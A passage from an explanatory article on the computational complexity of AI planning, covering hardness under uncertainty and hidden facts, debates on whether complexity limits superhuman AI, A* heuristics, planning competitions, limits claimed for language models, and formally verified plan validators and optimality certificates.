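Dropping any one of these conditions makes the problem intractable. A planner that accepts any plan doesn't need the condition that only one action produces each value, but dropping either of the others can make even the shortest plan exponentially long. Bäckström and Nebel call the one-action condition "very severe". The blocks world violates it, since putting a block down and stacking it both leave the hand empty.

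Classes of planning task also seem to be either easy or exponentially hard, with little in between. Bäckström and Jonsson consider every class defined by limiting the number and sign of preconditions and effects. Whether one wants any plan or the shortest one, each class is either in P or requires exponential time, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is the conjecture that it takes exponential time to decide whether a logical formula of a certain standard kind has a solution. A method whose time grew as 2^√n would be faster than exponential, needing only about a thousand steps for 100 facts, but no such method exists for any of the hard classes if the conjecture holds.

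Bylander called his results "not encouraging" for planners meant to work in every domain. He expected researchers to find many special kinds of task, each with its own fast method. He did not recommend banning complicated actions, because a language restricted enough to guarantee fast planning could not express most real problems.

### Uncertainty, hidden facts, numbers and other agents

All of these results are for classical planning. Dropping its simplifying assumptions usually makes planning harder still.

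Suppose first that actions have uncertain outcomes but the planner can always see the current state. If a robot hand sometimes drops a block, a fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough. The plan has to cover both the successful lift and the failed one, much as a chess strategy needs a reply to every possible move. Haslum and Jonsson note that the same model can cover other agents who act independently. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that deciding whether such a plan exists is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

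Hidden facts make planning harder in a different way, because a planner that cannot see the state must find one sequence of actions that works from every state it might be starting in. To do this, it must keep track of a set of possible states and work out what each action would do to all of them. With three facts there are eight states, but 2^8 = 256 sets of states. With ten facts there are 1,024 states and 2^1,024 sets, a number with 309 digits. Recording one set can take 1,024 bits, one for each state, while recording a single known state takes ten.

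With n facts, there are 2^n states and 2^(2^n) sets of states. Haslum and Jonsson use this to show that if a plan exists, there is one with at most 2^(2^n) steps, and that deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. (EXPSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with exponential memory.) Planning is still PSPACE-complete if only the starting state is uncertain and each action has a single outcome that does not depend on the state, because the planner can store the combined effect of many actions compactly and no action adds uncertainty.

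Most real planners can observe some facts but not others. They need a plan with branches, and they must plan over sets of possible states. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) proves that deciding whether there is a plan that is certain to succeed is then complete for 2-EXP, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2^n).

Given the probability of each outcome, a planner can look for a plan that is likely to succeed instead of one that is guaranteed to. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) uses the example of building a sandcastle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. Digging once and then building once succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. Skipping the moat and trying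 to build twice succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)^2 = 7/16, which is slightly better.

Each uncertain action can double the number of histories to add up, so after 30 there may be more than a billion. Littman and colleagues show that even evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is hard in general. A validator can check a classical plan quickly by following it once, but nobody knows an equally fast way to compute exactly how likely an uncertain plan is to succeed. Deciding whether a reasonably short fixed sequence is good enough is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems a program can solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a hard probability calculation. This class lies between NP and PSPACE, so the problem is probably easier than finding a plan of unlimited size, which is EXP-complete even when the state is visible.

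Omid Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that planning with probabilities, hidden facts and no time limit is undecidable. No program, however much time and memory it has, can correctly determine for every task whether a plan exists that succeeds with more than a given probability. The planner's knowledge is now a set of probabilities rather than a set of states, and these probabilities can take infinitely many values.

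Numeric variables can have the same effect. If a variable such as an amount of money can grow without limit, there are infinitely many states, and a few such variables can take the place of a Turing machine's tape. Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that numeric planning is undecidable in most forms. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) shows that a simple form of numeric planning is decidable with two numeric variables and nothing else, but undecidable with three, or with two and a single true-or-false fact.

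Even when planning is undecidable, a program can try longer and longer sequences of actions and will eventually find a plan if there is one, though it may never discover that there is none. Rintanen notes that classical planning stays in PSPACE when its numbers have a fixed range. A fuel gauge that reads from 0 to 100 therefore doesn't make planning undecidable, though it can make the search harder.

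Planning for a team is harder still when its members cannot share what they observe. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for two such agents with a common goal, over a limited number of steps, is complete for NEXP, a class like NP except that the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. If each agent makes one of two observations after every step, a 20-step plan must specify an action for each of 1,048,575 possible histories per agent. With a single agent, the planner could work through these histories one branch at a time. In a team, the best action after one history depends on what the partner will do, and the partner does not know which history the first agent has observed, so the planner has to choose all the actions together.

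The table lists these results by how each problem differs from classical planning. The last column gives what is known about whether a polynomial-time method could exist.

| Kind of planning | Difficulty | Proved by | Polynomial-time method ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | PSPACE-complete | Bylander, 1994 | If P ≠ PSPACE |
| Uncertain outcomes, visible state | EXP-complete | Littman, 1997 | Yes |
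| Uncertain outcomes, no observations | EXPSPACE-complete | Haslum and Jonsson, 1999 | Yes |
| Uncertain outcomes, some observations | 2-EXP-complete | Rintanen, 2004 | Yes |
| Known probabilities, short fixed sequence | NP^PP-complete | Littman and colleagues, 1998 | If P ≠ NP |
| Known probabilities, hidden facts, no time limit | Undecidable | Madani and colleagues, 1999 | Yes |
| Three numeric variables without limits | Undecidable | Helmert, 2002 | Yes |
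| Two agents with separate observations, limited steps | NEXP-complete | Bernstein and colleagues, 2002 | Yes |

### Which results rest on conjectures

The best-known results depend on conjectures. If P equalled PSPACE, a polynomial-time method could decide whether a plan exists for any classical planning task whose facts and actions are listed in full. Shortest plans for rearranging blocks could be found in polynomial time if P equalled NP. Few experts expect either equality to hold, but nobody has ruled them out. The claim that the hard classes of planning need fully exponential time relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

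The length of the Hanoi plan follows from simple arithmetic, and neither it nor the undecidability results depend on a conjecture. Planning with uncertain outcomes and a visible state is also provably hard. It is EXP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in EXP, and theorists have proved that some of those problems have no polynomial-time solution. The same argument covers problems complete for EXPSPACE, NEXP and 2-EXP, since these classes all contain EXP.

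Even classical planning is provably hard when problems are written in PDDL, a common notation. Bylander's theorem applies to descriptions that list every action separately, such as "pick up A" and "pick up B". In PDDL, the author can write "pick up x" once for all blocks, which can make the description much shorter. Helmert and Röger list classical planning in this notation as EXPSPACE-complete. Rintanen explains that the search does not take longer. Complexity theory measures work relative to the length of the description, so the same work counts as harder when the description is shorter. The description becomes exponentially shorter only if facts relate more and more objects at once. In the block domain, no fact relates more than two objects, so listing the actions separately makes the description only moderately longer, and the proof that PDDL planning is hard in general does not apply.

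## Does worst-case hardness limit a very capable AI?

Hardness results apply to every program, however intelligent. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh used this point as one of six arguments against a technological singularity, the moment when a machine starts to redesign itself and its intelligence grows exponentially. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity".

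Suppose a planner's running time doubles with each extra fact in the task, and computers double in speed every two years. The largest task it can solve in an hour then grows by one fact every two years. After 40 years, computers are about a million times faster, and the planner can handle 20 more facts. If the running time instead grows as 2^(2^n), where n is the number of facts, the same 40 years may not add even one. If a computer has just enough time for the 2^32 steps that five facts take, a computer 40 years later could perform 2^52 steps in the same time, but six facts take 2^64.

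Walsh conceded that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, and that AI researchers routinely use heuristics on problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he thought heuristics have limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problem well, "even approximately", though he gave no examples.

Yampolskiy replied that a machine does not have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, since many solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. That is a fair answer to a claim about superintelligence, but it doesn't guarantee optimal plans. He also suggested that other kinds of computer, such as quantum computers, could avoid most of the limits. The best general quantum search method needs about √N steps to search N possibilities. At equal speed, 200 facts would therefore be as hard for a quantum computer as 100 are for an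 ordinary one. That is a big improvement, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of facts. His other suggestion, hypercomputation, would need machines that nobody knows how to build.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, gives a much fuller reply. It answers a longer argument, which Gwern reconstructs mainly from posts by the writer Ramez Naam. According to that argument, most important tasks are in hard complexity classes, so any agent can solve only small ones. Even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than its rivals can, which brings slightly larger rewards and makes little difference in the long run. Gwern considers every step questionable or false. Walsh's claim is narrower, and some of it survives Gwern's objections.

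### Typical tasks and near-optimal plans

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits each city on a list once and returns to the start. It is NP-hard, yet Gwern notes that researchers have found the exact optimum for a list of 85,900 cities.

Planning has similar successes. Some planners translate the question "is there a plan of at most T time steps?" into a logical formula and give it to a program designed to solve such formulas. (Several actions can share a time step if they do not interfere with each other.) Gwern quotes results for one such planner, published by Rintanen in 2012. One airport task had 14,770 state variables, far more than the 100 that would defeat a planner that had to check every state. Rintanen's planner found a plan of 85 time steps and proved that no plan of 65 exists. It did not determine whether a plan of 66 to 84 steps exists, so this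 was a success for satisficing planning but only a partial one for optimal planning.

This is Gwern's best reply, because it rests on what programs have done. But past success does not guarantee success on the next task, and sometimes an opponent chooses the task. Gwern's example is Quicksort, a popular method for sorting lists. It is usually faster than merge sort, but an attacker who controls the list can force it into its slow worst case. Designers of security software have to take such cases seriously even if they almost never occur by chance.

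A user may also be happy with a plan that is nearly optimal. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. On a journey of 10,000 kilometres, that gap would be less than five kilometres. A logistics company would rarely care about the difference, although Gwern points out that saving 1 or 2 per cent can matter a great deal when profit margins are thin.

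However, Walsh was right that some problems are hard even to approximate. Suppose a map has 20 towns, and roads link some pairs of them. Give each pair with a road a distance of 1 and each pair without one a distance of 20,001. A tour that uses only roads has length 20, and any other tour is longer than 20,000. A method that always found a tour at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest would therefore find a roads-only tour whenever there was one. But deciding whether a map has such a tour is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee this unless P = NP. The same argument works for any other multiple. It doesn't apply to the world tour, because on a real globe a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route, and the artificial distances break this rule.

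Classical planning in general is just as hard to approximate. A planner guaranteed to come within a factor of 1,000 of the lowest cost would still have to determine whether a plan exists, which is PSPACE-complete by Bylander's theorem. Accepting a near-optimal plan helps in domains where some plan is easy to find, such as the blocks world, but not in general.

### Different problems, faster machines and narrow victories

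People can often change a problem instead of solving it. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human driver at navigating, but the owner can paint lines or put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its location. In planning terms, the owner has changed the world so that a simpler domain description is true of it. This can work very well if somebody controls the environment and the new problem still serves the original purpose. A plan that is optimal for the simplified warehouse may not be optimal once the cost of the changes is included.

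More hardware helps least with the hardest problems. If a method's running time grows as the cube of the task's size, a computer a million times faster can handle tasks 100 times larger. If the time doubles with each added fact, the faster computer can handle only about 20 more facts. Gwern is right that complexity classes ignore constant factors, so two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ enormously in what they can do. Unlike faster hardware, better algorithms can also change the rate of growth.

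In a contest, even a small lead can be decisive. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of about 2882, with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016, rated 3358. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we ignore draws, which also contribute to the expected score, and treat this as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the best move in every chess position, but Komodo can beat Carlsen without always playing it.

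Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, because they would only need better heuristics than people have. This seems to refute the idea that computational complexity keeps AI close to human level. But a planner can win every contest with plans that are far from optimal, so winning is no evidence that its plans are the best available.

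### How A* finds an optimal plan

Gwern's examples come mostly from outside planning. Within it, the best-known method for finding optimal plans is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. A* keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored. For each state s, it adds two numbers:

- g(s), the cost of the cheapest path it has found to s
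- h(s), a search heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost from s to the goal

A* takes the state with the lowest total, applies every applicable action to it and adds the resulting states to the list. It stops when the state it takes satisfies the goal.

A search heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, A* returns an optimal plan. Suppose A* were about to return a plan with a cost of eight when a plan with a cost of six existed. Some state on the six-cost plan would still be on A*'s list of states to explore. The cost of reaching that state plus its estimated remaining cost would be at most six, so A* would have explored it first.

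In the three-block problem, the number of unmet goal conditions is an admissible estimate. Only a stack action can make "A on B" or "B on C" true, and each stack action achieves only one of them. At the start the estimate is two, while the shortest plan takes six actions.

An estimate this low makes A* do unnecessary work. In the ten-step plan, step 4 put A on B too early. The resulting state has a path cost of four and one unmet condition, for an estimated total of five, so A* has to examine it before ruling out a five-step plan. The true remaining cost is six. A perfect heuristic would therefore have given a total of ten, and A* would have skipped the state.

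More accurate estimates therefore save work. Helmert and Mattmüller (2008), in *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, found that some practical heuristics usually give estimates proportional to the true cost, while others can underestimate it by arbitrarily large factors.

### Why an almost perfect estimate may not be enough

A very capable AI might invent much better search heuristics. In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2008) worked out how much that would help. They considered a heuristic equal to each state's true remaining cost minus a small constant, with a minimum of zero. They counted the states that A* would have to examine to prove that no lower-cost plan exists.

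One test domain is Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls there are 10,092,544 reachable states. The robot can take the balls in any order, so about half of these states lie on some optimal plan. If the heuristic is too low by one, each state on an optimal plan looks as if it might lead to a plan one step shorter than the optimum, so A* has to check all 5,046,269 of them. If the heuristic is too low by three, A* has to examine 10,092,510 states, all but 34 of the total, so the heuristic is practically useless.

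The number of states also grows rapidly in the blocks world. Helmert and Röger considered a single tower whose top block has to move to the bottom while the others keep their order. If A*'s estimate is too low by one, it has to examine at least 914 states for eight blocks and 103,071,652 for fifteen.

This helps to explain why neither of two leading optimal planners of the time could solve more than eight of the 20 standard Gripper tasks. A simple search without any estimate also solved those eight quickly. FF, a satisficing planner, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds, and a person would see at once how to carry the balls across. Helmert and Röger observe that the main difficulty is in proving that no shorter plan exists, rather than in finding the optimal one.

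Such an accurate heuristic is also unlikely to be available. They note that, for the standard test domains where optimal planning is NP-hard, a program could compute one in polynomial time only if P = NP.

The blocks-world results concern specially chosen families of tasks, so typical blocks-world tasks may be easier. Gripper has only one task for each number of balls, so its worst case is also its average case. But the result covers only searches that rely on exploring states and estimating costs, as A* does. A planner that treats the balls as interchangeable needs to record only how many are in each place. For 16 balls on the floor of two rooms, that leaves 17 possible counts instead of 65,536 arrangements. Such a planner can solve Gripper tasks optimally in polynomial time.

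Helmert and Röger also cite a program for Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The program solved 5 of 90 standard problems with a basic search and 57 with techniques specific to Sokoban, although some of those techniques removed the guarantee of an optimal solution.

A cleverer AI might therefore gain more from noticing a task's structure than from estimating costs more precisely. Using that structure is a way of changing the problem, as Gwern suggests, but it keeps the guarantee of optimality.

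### How optimal planners perform in competitions

The 2023 International Planning Competition tested optimal planners on seven new domains, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. The winner, Ragnarok, which combines several search methods, solved 77 tasks (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023 International Planning Competition*). The runners-up solved 74 and 73, and a baseline planner that searched with no cost estimate solved 50.

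Eleven of the 22 competing planners did worse than the blind search. This is partly because half of the entrants had poor or no support for effects that depend on the current state, which the Rubik's Cube domain requires. Even without that domain, blind search solved 42 tasks, while another baseline using LM-cut, an established admissible heuristic, solved 34. A likely reason is that LM-cut takes much longer to process each state, so it has to rule out many states to be worth the time. Ragnarok solved 67 of the same tasks, so better methods do help.

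In the satisficing competition, a planner received up to one point per task, depending on how its plan's cost compared with that of a reference plan. A plan that cost twice as much earned half a point. Scorpion Maidu won with 71.9 points. This score can't be compared directly with Ragnarok's 77 tasks, because it measures plan quality as well as success. The task sets were probably different too. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) says that the satisficing planners had the same tasks as those in a third competition, for speed, but doesn't say that the optimal planners did.

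The results within one domain are more informative. In a domain about fitting quantum programs onto real quantum hardware, the best satisficing planner scored 19.7 points, while no optimal planner solved more than 14 tasks. According to Taitler and colleagues, finding some plan for these tasks seems fairly easy, but finding an optimal or near-optimal one remains difficult. The high score suggests that satisficing planners often found plans nearly as good as the reference plans anyway, though they could not prove how good their plans were.

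Satisficing planners have improved a great deal. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) ran 29 planners from past competitions on the same modern computers, using tasks from 42 domains. The best planner from 2000 solved 537 tasks, and the best from 2023 solved 953. But no planner was best in every domain. In one domain, about moving goods through scanning machines, a planner from 2000 called System R solved all 30 tasks, while almost none of the others solved more than 20.

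Lequen and colleagues treat the 2023 competition as the most recent one for classical planners. The International Planning Competition also announced an optimal track for 2026, but that track is for planning with numeric variables, a different and generally harder problem.

### Do language models have a lower limit?

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that language models face a much tighter limit than other programs. Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that compares each token with the others in the text. Sikka and Sikka estimate that processing a text of N tokens takes about N² × d operations, where d is the number of values that represent each token. This total depends on the length of the text, not the difficulty of the question. They measured one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and found that it performed 109,243,372,873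 operations on any input of 17 tokens.

They conclude from this that if a prompt contains a task whose difficulty grows as n³ or faster, where n is smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They base the proof on a theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that some problems can be solved within a given time limit but not within a smaller one. They extend the conclusion to agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks) and to models that check other models' answers.

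The premise is sound, but the conclusion is far too strong. With 17 tokens, n is at most 16, and multiplying two 16-by-16 tables of numbers in the ordinary way takes 4,096 multiplications. The small model performs more than 26 million times as many operations, so if it gets the answer wrong, the reason is not a lack of computation. n³ is always less than N² × d when n is smaller than both N and d, and d is typically in the thousands.

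One of their examples is also easier than they suggest. They say a model cannot work out how many strings of length k can be made from n tokens, because listing all the strings takes exponential time. But the answer is n^k, which can be calculated without listing them. For two tokens and a length of ten, it is 1,024.

A more basic problem is that the limit applies to each token, not to the whole answer. A processor also does a limited amount of work in each cycle, and it solves larger problems by running for more cycles. A language model can similarly write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue. Sikka and Sikka doubt that the extra text in reasoning models is enough. One of their reasons is that each step has the same limited complexity, but that is equally true of a processor's cycles. Their other reason is that the token budget is far too small for many tasks.

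The second reason is a real constraint. The Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, too many for the context window of about one million tokens that Sikka and Sikka give for leading models. Errors also accumulate in long answers. A model with an independent 99.99 per cent chance of getting each move right has about a 90 per cent chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten discs, and almost no chance of completing the 20-disc version. Sikka and Sikka cite an Apple study in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on harder versions of this puzzle. Such failures matter in practice, but they don't establish a limit at n³.

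A model can avoid much of this constraint by using outside programs. It can write a dozen lines of code that print every move for a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, or write a planning task in PDDL and pass it to a classical planner. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems can do more than a single model. This considerably weakens their claim about agents, since many agents can run code. Planning is still hard in general for the outside program, and it will solve the wrong problem if the model describes the task incorrectly.

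Checking is also often easier than they suggest. They argue that, without bounds or other shortcuts, confirming that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with every other tour, about 6 × 10^16 in all. But exact solvers do use bounds, and researchers have used them to prove that a tour of 85,900 cities is optimal. A validator can check that a plan is valid by following it once, however hard the plan was to find.

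A model can also write a proof for a separate program to check line by line. The program rejects a faulty proof, so the model can try again instead of giving a false answer. Sikka and Sikka themselves mention AlphaGeometry2, which pairs a language model with a program that makes strictly logical deductions, as one way to reduce the problem. But a proof that no better plan exists can be extremely long. If every such proof were short and quick to check, NP would equal PSPACE, which few experts believe.

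### What hardness rules out

Unless P = PSPACE, no planner, including a superhuman AI that runs on an ordinary computer, can be fast, general and always optimal at once. If its plans are always optimal, it must be slow on some tasks or fail to solve them.

Worst-case hardness does not stop an AI from quickly finding optimal plans in many particular domains, or very good plans in many more. It does not limit how far an AI can surpass people, who also have limited time and memory and rarely find optimal plans for large tasks.

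## Can a plan be proved correct or optimal?

Finding a plan can take exponential time, but checking one is usually quick. A validator such as VAL steps through the plan from the starting state. For each action, it checks that every precondition is true in the current state, then applies the action's effects. After the last action, it checks that the goal has been reached. If any check fails, the validator rejects the plan.

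For the six-step solution to the three-block problem, a validator checks 14 preconditions, makes 27 changes to the facts and checks the two parts of the goal. For the ten-step solution, it checks 23 preconditions. Validation time grows roughly in proportion to the plan's length because the validator processes only the actions in the plan. A planner also has to search through alternative actions, which makes it much slower.

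A validator can easily check plans that are far too long for a person to check. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a 1,729-step plan for a lift-control task, and VAL confirmed that it was valid. But checking time grows with the plan's length, so checking the shortest plan for the 64-disc Tower of Hanoi would still take centuries.

### Proving that the validator works

A validator is much simpler than a planner, so it is less likely to contain mistakes. But *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports several mistakes in existing validators. One of these validators, VAL, could treat two different facts as the same if the names in them formed the same string when joined. For example, if an action required P to be true of the objects OA and OB, VAL would accept a state in which P was true only of O and AOB,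 because both pairs spell OAOB. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted.

VAL also rejected some valid plans that contained an action with no preconditions, and it crashed on 111 tasks from past planning competitions. Another validator, INVAL, could run forever if the object types in a domain description referred to each other in a circle. Apart from the crashes, testing on the competition tasks would not have revealed these bugs.

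Abdulaziz and Lammich then built a validator and proved it correct using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write mathematical proofs and checks every step). They first defined a valid plan in mathematical notation. The definition takes about 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of C++ for the corresponding part of VAL, so a reader can more easily check that it is correct. They then wrote a faster program and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the task is well formed and the plan meets the definition. The validator is much faster than INVAL and about as fast as VAL on most of the domains they tried.

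This proof covers every possible plan, but not the code that reads the PDDL files or the code that displays the result. A mistake in either could still lead the program to check the wrong plan or report the wrong answer.

The meaning of PDDL is not always clear either. It lets an author declare that a type of object belongs to either of two broader types, but validators handle this declaration differently. Abdulaziz and Lammich left the feature out. A proof assistant can show that a program matches a definition, but people have to agree on the definition.

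The definition of a correct plan becomes more complicated when actions take time and can overlap. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, use the example of two passengers and two lifts. A lift's door must stay open the whole time a passenger is entering, not just at the start. Their validator lists every moment when an action starts or ends, and checks that conditions like this one hold between those moments. It also rejects plans in which two actions interfere, for instance if one changes a fact at the exact moment the other needs it.

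VAL requires the user to set a minimum gap between interfering actions, and it rejects valid plans if the gap is too large. Abdulaziz and Koller avoid this by calculating times as exact fractions. Their validator gave the same result as VAL on every plan in their tests. It was consistently slower but never took more than a second.

### Why six steps is the minimum

A validator can confirm that a plan for the three-block problem takes six minutes. To show that the plan is optimal, one also has to prove that no plan takes five minutes or less.

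This case, where C starts on A and the goal is A on B and B on C, has a short proof.

1. A starts on the table and must end up on B, so the hand has to lift A and place it at least once.
2. B starts on the table and must end up on C, so the hand also has to lift and place B at least once.
3. The hand can't lift A until C is off it, so it has to lift C. It then has to place C somewhere, because it must be empty before it can lift A.
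4. Each action either lifts one block or places one block. Three lifts and three placements therefore take at least six actions.

Since a valid six-step plan exists, six is the minimum. The proof is based on something that every possible plan must do, so most of the plans don't have to be examined individually.

The same argument can give too low a minimum. In a deadlock, where A and B each sit on the block where the other has to go, counting one lift and one placement for each gives four actions. But one of them has to go on the table first, so the shortest plan takes six. A proof that six is the minimum has to account for the deadlock.

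With many overlapping deadlocks, the proof must show that no smaller set of extra moves would break all of them. Nobody knows how to keep this proof short in every case. If every optimal block plan had a short proof of optimality that a program could check quickly, every "no" answer to an NP-complete problem would have a short, quickly checkable proof too, which most complexity theorists doubt. For planning in general, short proofs of optimality would even make NP equal to PSPACE.

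Someone also has to find the proof. Dean and Naibo (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that discovering a mathematical proof typically involves an unbounded search, whereas checking one does not. An optimal planner has an advantage in finding a proof because it must rule out every better plan before it stops. If it records how it ruled them out, another program can check the record.

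### Certificates that no plan exists

A certificate is a record that lets an independent checker confirm a particular answer, though it doesn't prove that the planner will always be right. *Proof Logging for Optimal Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) sets out what is needed to check each kind of answer. To show that a plan is valid, the plan itself is enough. Showing that no plan exists requires a certificate of unsolvability. Showing that a plan is optimal requires both a valid plan and a certificate that no plan costs less.

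Planners sometimes report that no plan exists when one does. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz built a formally verified version of the method that translates planning into logical formulas. Comparing it with a leading planner of the same type, they found that the leading planner sometimes wrongly reported that there was no plan of a certain length. A user who relied on such a report might accept a longer plan than necessary or give up on a solvable task.

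Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert developed certificates of unsolvability for classical planning from 2017 onwards. One way to prove that a task has no plan is to describe a set of states that the planner can never leave. For example, a robot in a corridor has to get into a locked room, but the only key is inside the room. Consider all the states in which the robot is in the corridor, the door is locked and the key is in the room. A checker needs to confirm three things:

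- The starting state is in the set.
- Every action that the robot can take from a state in the set leads to another state in the set.
- No state in the set meets the goal.

If the corridor also has 20 lamps that the robot can turn on and off, the robot can reach more than a million states. The certificate stays short because it does not need to mention the lamps. In other tasks, the only known description of the set may be nearly as long as a list of its states.

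A certificate is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it, so researchers have started to verify the checkers too. *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* presents a checker for Eriksson's certificates and proves it correct in Lean 4, another proof assistant. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends verified certification to tasks in which actions take time.

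### Certificates that a plan is optimal

*Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) tests two ways to certify that a plan is optimal. One is to prove that a modified version of the task is unsolvable. To certify that six is the lowest cost in the three-block problem, a program adds a cost counter to the task and forbids any action that would bring the total to six or more. If the modified task has no plan, every plan for the original costs at least six.

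This can make an easy task very hard. Suppose a planner has to turn on 20 lights, each with its own switch. With a good search heuristic, A* can find an optimal plan after exploring 20 states. But to prove that 19 actions are not enough, the same method may have to explore 1,048,555 states of the new task, because its heuristic no longer detects most of the dead ends.

The other approach uses the planner's own reasoning. The certificate starts with simple facts, for example that no cost is below zero, and derives lower limits on the cost of reaching the goal from different states. Suppose a state allows only two actions. One costs six and leads to a state from which the goal costs at least two more. The other costs four and leads to a state from which the goal costs at least five more. The totals are eight and nine, so reaching the goal from the original state must cost at least eight. The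 certificate repeats this step until it has a limit for the plan's starting state.

Mugdan and colleagues tried this on 1,827 standard tasks. They gave the planner 30 minutes and 3.5 GiB of memory to find a plan and produce its certificate, and gave the checker up to four hours. The table shows the results for a search without a heuristic and for A* with h^max, a simple admissible heuristic.

| Search | Solved without a certificate | Solved with a certificate | Certificate checked |
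|---|---|---|---|
| No heuristic | 700 | 620 | 607 |
| h^max | 793 | 652 | 558 |

Producing a certificate made the planner about ten times slower on average. Every certificate that the checker finished checking was correct, so the others are missing because time or memory ran out, not because the plans were wrong. The h^max certificates were often larger because they need a separate proof for every state that the planner skipped because of the heuristic. A better heuristic can therefore add work to the proof, even though it usually shortens the search.

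These searches also solve fewer tasks than the best optimal planners. On the 1,190 tasks in which every action costs the same, A* with the stronger LM-cut heuristic solved 549 without certificates, while the best method with checked certificates solved 364. Users who insist on a proof may therefore get no plan for some tasks that a planner could otherwise solve.

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, proposed a more general kind of certificate. It describes a condition on pairs, each made up of a state and the cost so far. To prove that every plan costs at least B, the certificate has to show that:

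- the condition is true of the starting state with a cost of zero
- if it is true before an action, it is still true afterwards, as long as the total cost stays below B
- it is never true of a state that meets the goal at a cost below B

The proof for the three-block problem fits this pattern. The condition is that the cost so far plus the number of lifts and placements still needed is at least six. At the start, the cost is zero and six are needed. Each action adds one to the cost and reduces the number needed by at most one, so the total never falls below six. At the goal, no more lifts or placements are needed, so the cost is at least six.

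A real certificate expresses all this as inequalities between whole numbers, in which each fact counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. For example, "x is clear, x is on the table and the hand is empty" becomes the requirement that the three numbers add up to at least 3. This lets planners use VeriPB, a proof checker that researchers already use for other optimisation problems.

Dold and colleagues find that recording the proof multiplies A*'s running time by at most a constant factor, if the heuristic can also justify its estimates with at most a constant-factor slowdown. They show how to produce the proofs for h^max and for pattern databases, which make their estimates by solving a simplified task that keeps only some of the facts. They conjecture that many other planning methods can use the same system. A constant factor can still be large, as the tenfold slowdown in the earlier experiments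 shows.

The certificate also grows with the search, because it needs an entry for every state that A* explores. In the Gripper task with 16 balls, A* explores about five million states even with an almost perfect heuristic. This kind of certificate would have to cover all of them, though it would still save the checker from repeating the search.

The theory behind these certificates has since been checked by machine. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, shows that a valid certificate guarantees a minimum cost, and that A* can produce one with either of the two heuristics. Language models did much of the work, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash used for the first part under frequent guidance, and Claude Fable 5 for the rest with little intervention. Isabelle checks each step of the proofs, so readers don't have to trust the models'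 reasoning, but they still have to check that the definitions and theorems accurately represent those in the original paper.

Language models can help with proofs like this, but the plans they write aren't necessarily optimal. Corrêa and colleagues know of no method that guarantees optimal plans when a language model generates them by itself.

### Correct proofs about the wrong task

A proof about a plan is only as reliable as the domain description. If the description in the lift example omits the rule that the door must be closed while the lift moves, even a formally verified validator will accept a plan that moves the lift with its door open.

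If the description leaves out a possible action, such as taking a shortcut between two buildings, the plan may still work, but a certificate of optimality may be wrong about the real world. A certificate of unsolvability can be wrong for the same reason, as the locked-room proof would be if the robot could climb through a window.

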